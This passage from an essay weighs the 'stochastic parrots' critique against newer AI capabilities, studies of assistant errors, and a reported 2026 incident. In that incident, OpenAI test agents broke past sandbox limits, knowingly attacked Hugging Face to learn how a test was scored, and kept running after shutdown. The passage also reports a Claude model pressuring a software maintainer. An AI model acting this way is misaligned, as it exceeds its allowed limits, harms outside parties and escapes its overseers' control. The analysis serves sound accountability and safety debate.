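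Mitchell's table also fits poorly with Bender's advice. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) tell writers to describe what people build or use a system to do, and to assign agency to people and never to the system. The table lists "System" in the column for who is in control. Both can be right about responsibility, because people choose to cede control. But a description that mentions only people's choices leaves out what the software did afterwards, and a break-in at Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, gave that omission practical importance in July 2026.

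### Errors in news, hiring and easy questions

Errors are still common in ordinary use. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31% the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

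Broadcasters have a stake in the study's findings because the assistants compete with them for readers. Companies have replaced the models since the study, which did not measure how many people believed the wrong answers.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested that kind of trust in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose among job applicants for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, participants favored the same race up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor or unimportant.

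The 90% figure is the top of a range, and the participants were not going to work with anyone they picked. Wilson and colleagues also set the bias themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence of how biased hiring software is. It measures how much people defer to the software, and the result is good evidence for the account of harm that Bender, Gebru and Mitchell share. But it counts against Mitchell's remedy, because participants could have rejected every recommendation and mostly didn't.

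*Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 study by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested the reliability of 18 much newer models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the results overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. Even so, a user who gets the right answer on one try learns less about the system than it seems.

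### Four claims in one phrase

Systems that fail this way have also solved major open problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported. In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. By the end of November the list of solved problems included the Riemann hypothesis. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that such results have put his field "in turmoil" and that he is among those who fear for their jobs.

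This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper's description of a language model as a program that "haphazardly" stitches words together. But people use "stochastic parrot" to mean many things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) separates seven claims made under that name, and argues that a critic who loses the argument on one can move to another without admitting it. Four claims matter to the question of where harm comes from: that language models have no communicative intent, that their output is unreliable, that their abilities are narrow, and that the harm they do does not depend on their abilities.

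The theorems refute at least the strong form of the claim about narrow abilities. According to one version in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a model's competence is a brittle surface pattern that should collapse on problems unlike those in its training data. Open problems are a severe test of this because nobody could have put their answers in the training data. A reader of the essay recalls that Bender and Koller's 2020 paper treated even correctly finishing the sentence "Three plus five equals" as beyond any pure language model.

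The word "pure" matters because developers now do much more than train a model to predict text. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, an early 2026 column in The Argument, makes this its main objection to the phrase. Its author installed GPT-2, which has had only the first stage of training, on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. When asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a rambling passage about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters.

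After the first stage of training, developers of current models train them to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers the developers prefer. According to a column in The Argument, almost all the intelligent behavior people see comes from these later stages, so "stochastic parrot" describes an unfinished product. The column calls the phrase "highbrow misinformation", meaning a statement that is rarely literally false but leaves readers worse informed. One reader replied that the later stages only shift the probabilities, and that nearly all of a model's information comes from the first stage.

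Both have a point. A current model still produces text piece by piece according to probabilities, but training has also shifted those probabilities toward answers that solve the problem or satisfy the user, so they no longer simply reflect what would come next on a web page. "It predicts the next word" therefore fairly describes how a model produces text but is little help in predicting what that text will be like.

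Mitchell answered in March 2026 with a post titled *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she says the phrase applies to language models, not to the "AI systems" that companies build around them. She also says it was meant to name an error in logic, in which people conclude that a fluent program is intelligent because they associate fluent language with intelligence. The essay's readers also discuss a passage in which one of the 2021 authors explains that "parroting" meant repeating small spans, each chosen because it is a probable continuation, and never replaying whole texts.

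This is fair to the 2021 paper, which was about language models and warned that readers would see a mind in the text. But it only partly answers the objection, because instruction training and reinforcement learning change the language model itself, before anyone builds a product around it. Mitchell's distinction also counts against using the phrase to dismiss ChatGPT or Claude, since by her account those products are not stochastic parrots.

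Bender concedes less. She published her own update, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, in May and discussed the subject again in an IEEE Spectrum interview in June. In her January article she had written that today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but "at a fundamental level" still only manipulate linguistic form. She suggests that when a model seems to reason, its testers may be mistaking likely sequences of words for reasoning, and adds that claims of ability extrapolate from a limited set of test questions. This is a good warning about benchmarks, and the gap between 98% and 86% on easy questions supports it. But it doesn't explain a correct proof of an open theorem, which is valid whether or not the process that produced it counts as reasoning.

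The 2021 paper's claim about intent holds up best. In *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the parrot passage, Salvaggio (2026) argues that although the training text is full of people sharing their thoughts, the model receives only the surface of those exchanges and none of the intent behind them. Giving a chatbot live train times makes it more useful, he thinks, but it is still turning text into more text. He has most trouble with the paper's further claim that the output reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, because companies work hard to adjust the output to an imagined reader. For agents, he has dropped the parrot comparison and prefers "stochastic flocks", according to Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*.

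No theorem a model proves could refute the claim about intent, because a proof is valid whether or not anyone meant it. But then the claim can't be used to predict what a model will fail to do, as Bender and Koller used it in 2020. It now matters only for moral questions, such as who is responsible when a chatbot gives false medical advice. Since there is no speaker to hold to account, the company is responsible.

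Models also remain unreliable, though this matters least in mathematics. The Unique Games proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step, so one correct proof makes up for any number of failed attempts. Most mathematicians still do some of the checking themselves. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find errors in a promising argument, then reading it critically himself. People reading the news or job applications have no equivalent of Lean, and participants in the hiring experiment often followed biased recommendations.

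The claim that harm does not depend on ability is partly right. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that if these decisions need judgment, elected politicians who hand them to a chatbot are shirking a duty. She also expects the chatbot to reproduce old biases. A better chatbot might avoid those biases, but even one that chose contractors perfectly would not be accountable to voters.

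Surveillance is a stronger case, because greater accuracy can increase the harm. More accurate face-labeling programs would have treated the darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* more fairly, but accuracy also helps a government track protesters. Bender notes that face recognition can endanger people's lives both when it works and when it fails. Similarly, the better software gets at finding security holes, the more harm it can do if misused. These cases contradict the simple version of the critics' view, in which harm comes from error and better systems are safer.

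### Power instead of accuracy

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue that hype does damage even when it describes AI correctly, so the critique should not rest on accuracy. They think hype helps the industry gather money and power, spread AI quickly across sectors, and leave citizens with little say over where the technology goes, which they call "AI entrenchment". The three University of Michigan researchers argued in October that most critics treat hype as false claims and propose to educate the public about the technology. They instead recommend contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of hype's promoters and building enough collective power to pursue other plans for AI.

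Bender had already moved some way in this direction. Her January article ends by describing AI as a means of centralizing power, and she points to the minerals, energy, water and cheap labor that data centers and data work consume. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not weaken this kind of argument. If anything, a company that owns a machine able to do such work has more power, and citizens have more reason to want a say in how the company uses it.

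Accuracy is harder to set aside than Green and colleagues suggest. Showing that a company's claims are false is one of the best ways to undermine its legitimacy, and a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic program still has to find out whether it works. Analyzing who benefits from a capable system also cannot establish whether it might pursue an aim its owner never chose.

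## Since July 2026: the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in and who is responsible

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell works. OpenAI's staff had loosened the models' safeguards and let the tests continue after several warnings. This fits the view that harm comes from people who trust a system too much. But nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack another company, and a less capable system would probably have failed to break in.

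OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger model that it had not released. The test had 898 puzzles, each with some hidden text that a model could reach only by exploiting a bug, as Salvaggio explains in *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026). The agents were not supposed to have open access to the internet. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reconstruct the events from OpenAI's own disclosures:

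| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Staff notice an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No shutdown |
| June 27 | A security alert leads researchers to a message board that about 1,200 agents are using | Staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Another alert shows that agents have taken control of an internal tool | Partial fixes; tests resume on July 7 |
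| July 10–13 | About 700 agents take part in the break-in at Hugging Face | No shutdown |
| July 19–20 | After a further alert, OpenAI confirms that its models broke in | Research models shut down on July 23, but staff find a copy still running on July 29 |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI then admitted its role, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face said at first that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but that the company had found no changes to its public models, according to Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026).

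### The case against the word "rogue"

Bender had talked about agents two months before the break-in, on the podcast she presents with Hanna. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played a clip from a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had just held on AI as an existential threat. In the clip, the researcher David Krueger said the danger of losing control came from agents, not chatbots. Bender replied that agents were "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Hanna said the danger depended on how much control people ceded. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal of Northeastern University, added that nobody who debates nuclear weapons treats the bombs as having agency.

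Hanna's remark fits the break-in better than Bender's. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, told Stokel-Walker that what stood out was the agent's ability to combine several weaknesses and keep pursuing its objective into a live system. Random actions would not have achieved this. Maréchal is right that people are responsible for weapons, but the break-in differs from a bombing because nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as the target.

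Bender and Hanna discussed the incident in the August 3 episode of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. In the episode's notes, they complain that Sam Altman was claiming that the "Singularity", when self-improving machines overtake people, had already arrived, and that some news outlets were happy to help him. The complaint is fair, since a break-in at one company is no evidence of a Singularity. But it is about publicity, and doesn't explain why the agents attacked.

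Allies of the two have said more about the cause. Salvaggio blames OpenAI's decisions to turn off the models' safety mechanisms, leave them an indirect route to the internet, and set impossible tasks without giving them a way to quit. The tasks included 198 puzzles that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among them. He also objects to treating 1,200 agents as a crowd. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased model, which OpenAI names as the main driver of the attack, so one bad tendency could be repeated hundreds of times.

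Salvaggio overstates some of this. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, which is less than turning off every safety mechanism. And a puzzle may be solvable even if no model has solved it. But if a model isn't allowed to give up, its makers should expect it to try unacceptable ways to continue.

Nguyen and colleagues make the legal version of the argument in a report for Princeton University. They classify the incident under "AI model hazards", their term for ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They say that people set the agents' goals and limits, and that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may end up making OpenAI's defense for it. They also note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

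Their best evidence is that OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in and restarted the tests after the third. Its staff were specialists, unlikely to mistake fluent text for a mind, but they seem to have relied too much on their own controls. Mitchell's advice to keep a person who can say "no" to an agent would not have been enough here, because OpenAI had such people and they let the test continue.

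### What the agents were after

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, a safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Early reports had said they went to Hugging Face for the test's hidden answers.

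At least one agent understood the rules. In a passage Salvaggio reproduces from METR, an agent noted that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but concluded that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. According to an online explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, at least 20 of 1,206 agents weighed whether to join the attack or other cheating. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any did.

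The agent's text stated the limit correctly, but the agent went past it, so this was not an error like the mistranslated "good morning" of 2017. The agent could have done this without hating anyone or being conscious. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, writes that in May OpenAI was training a model to work with other agents and to keep trying even when a task felt impossible. If similar training shaped the model that led the attack, OpenAI rewarded it for persisting, and it persisted more than OpenAI wanted.

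Patel also describes the agents as three successive "civilizations". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, calls this preposterous, and he is right that the word makes copies of a model leaving notes for each other sound like a society. But Higgins also says the agents were coordinating as instructed, which is hard to reconcile with a message board they improvised. He argues that either OpenAI permitted access to Hugging Face or its restrictions were badly built. The restrictions surely were badly built, but they mattered so much only because the model would attack outsiders when they failed.

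Higgins makes a better point about METR's evidence. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, or OpenAI's own investigation, so its report can't show how much of the blame belongs to management. This doesn't undermine what METR found in the agents' messages. But an agent's written reasoning may not reliably show what caused its behavior, so "seemed" is the right word for its motive.

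A test in Britain helps to rule out the innocent explanation that the models failed to recognize that the targets were real. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. When researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

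So the model had the information, and giving it more did not help. It may not have treated what it was told as true, since models often see artificial scenarios in training. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to tell whether they had improved. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, rejects the word “rogue” as anthropomorphism that hides more important issues, though he still finds the incidents worrying. In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German wiki and impersonated an administrator. OpenAI reportedly knew about this for months without disclosing it.

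### Two descriptions of one failure

Much of the argument about "rogue" agents is about what the word means. Woodward and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, hardly disagree about what happened. Woodward told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue, because OpenAI gave it a task and it cheated to do it. Hobbhahn said it had gone rogue in the sense that it did something clearly unintended, but he did not claim that it had developed malicious goals of its own.

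"Flawed system" and "misaligned system" are compatible explanations here too. Breaking into another company to learn how a test is scored was misalignment, because OpenAI did not intend it. It was also a failure of management, because OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by isolating the test properly or stopping it in June. OpenAI could also have prevented it by training a model that stopped at a limit the model had itself identified. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The virus's lack of intentions doesn't excuse the laboratory, but investigators still want to know how dangerous the virus is.

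The two accounts do differ over capability. The break-in is further evidence against the simple view that better systems are safer, since the more capable of the two models did most of the damage. But proponents of extinction warnings can't claim much more than that. The agents had a narrow goal, the damage was small, and Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that OpenAI couldn't control them. That claim was barely tested before July 23, because OpenAI had barely tried to control them. OpenAI did then shut the models down, though it took six days to find the last copy.

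How people describe the break-in matters less for liability than Nguyen and colleagues fear, because people on nearly every side already hold OpenAI responsible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the incident was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Hobbhahn, who worries about misalignment, said that whoever builds the AI has to be able to contain it.

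Evidence of misalignment could even strengthen a case against OpenAI. If a company knew that its training produced models that break rules to finish a task, running them with weak containment looks more negligent, and the company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agents did. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS, cites media reports suggesting that OpenAI had been warned about its training approach. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). To prove that, the state will probably need to examine both what managers decided and what they knew about the model.

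How the break-in is described matters most for prevention. If poor containment is the whole problem, companies can fix it with isolated test networks and a rule that tests stop at the first alert. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had only just begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions, which he thinks should be standard practice. If the model's tendencies are part of the problem, these measures are still worth taking, but they have to keep working as models get better at defeating them. Companies would also have to change how they train models, which alignment researchers study.

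The incident also exposes a gap in the laws that Bender, Gebru and Mitchell asked for in 2023, which mostly concern products. The model that led this attack had never been released. IAPS points out that no federal rule requires American companies to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. Fowler writes that Anthropic checked its own records after the break-in, found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' data, and chose to disclose them.

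### Existing law and voluntary promises

Gebru thinks the way to hold companies to account is to apply the law. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026). Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said executives market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". In her view, they lobby for "self-policing" to avoid being "liable through existing laws". She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

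"Faulty, unreliable" doesn't fit agents that broke into a well-defended company very well. Her point about liability still holds, because companies are responsible for dangerous products whether they work or are defective. Existing law has also been quicker than any new statute. Nguyen and colleagues report that by early November the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident.

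Some people who fear misalignment share her distrust of voluntary promises. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, complained that such promises let companies assess their own models, and that "somehow it seems like no model is ever high risk" by their internal tests. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) reports that he prefers a plan from Demis Hassabis for an industry regulator modeled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. The regulator would have a mostly independent board and could withdraw a model's certification. This is still self-regulation, so it would probably not satisfy Gebru, but it has a penalty that the White House accord lacks.

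The accord has since become somewhat more specific. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, so Gebru's criticism still applies, though "capture" suggests that the companies took over a regulator when there hardly was one.

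But existing law isn't enough by itself, because it mostly works after somebody has been hurt and has found out who did it. Hugging Face could trace thousands of automated actions, but the owner of a small website might never know who attacked it. A duty to report incidents would need new legislation. That is compatible with Gebru's view, since in 2023 she and her coauthors wanted new disclosure laws.

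Bender has a different objection to international rules. Discussing the Sanders panel, she said that a treaty on AI would differ from one on nuclear weapons, because governments would be making promises about what private companies do. But governments already make such promises in treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its members to ban private individuals and companies from making chemical weapons.

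### Real harms, and who profits from the warnings

In interviews between September and November, Gebru also repeated the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, including autonomous weapons. Bender made a similar argument on November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), she worried that the money pouring into AI could buy influence over officials and turn regulators' attention toward hypothetical dangers. She wanted regulators to attend to harms to the environment, workers, education and healthcare, and to listen to people who live near data centers or whose bosses have replaced them with software.

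Her allies on the left are divided. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) accuses executives of drawing attention away from data centers and AI weapons while they get rich. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation the same day, Futrelle (2026) urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. After Democrats won the November elections, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, accused the party's leaders of courting the industry and "AI safety" grifters.

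Alex Turner's case does not fit the distraction argument well. He says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, one of the harms Gebru has in mind, yet he ranks the risk of extinction higher. His fear of extinction evidently did not stop him from acting on the nearer problem. This agrees with the Zurich survey experiments, but one researcher's decision is weak evidence of how Congress divides its time.

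The journalist Kelsey Piper replies that the list of "real" harms has shifted, and she is partly right. In 2021 Bender and her colleagues emphasized energy use, biased training data and synthetic text. In 2023 they put exploited workers and stolen data near the top, and Bender's list in November 2026 included education and healthcare. But most of these were additions, and energy use stayed on the list. The list could be expected to grow as more people used the products. Still, the shift counts against treating "real" as a fixed category, because a break-in by autonomous agents would have sounded speculative in 2023 and had happened by July 2026.

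Gebru also thinks the warnings serve the people who give them. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every single human but AI could. She thinks such talk carries a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She said companies had been "amping up this rhetoric" before selling shares to the public and seeking defense contracts, and were now using the rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. Her argument is hard to test if both selling shares and declining to sell them count as evidence of self-interest.

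Some people who give these warnings don't stand to gain from them, which counts against the theory that the fear is marketing. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Franzen is less worried about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill others.

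Anthropic's own conduct is harder to interpret. Eleven days after the company's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Holding back products costs money, so advertising alone wouldn't explain these decisions. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

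Amodei's proposals for legislation are better evidence against the charge. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. These rules would bind Anthropic too, but he opposes a general pause, and a company as rich as Anthropic can afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Gebru had used the same phrase to accuse companies of trying to escape the law, whereas Sacks was accusing Amodei of trying to write it. Both can point to Anthropic's conduct, since it signed the voluntary accord and then asked for binding rules. How Anthropic lobbies once Congress is considering a bill will be better evidence of its motives than Amodei's essays.
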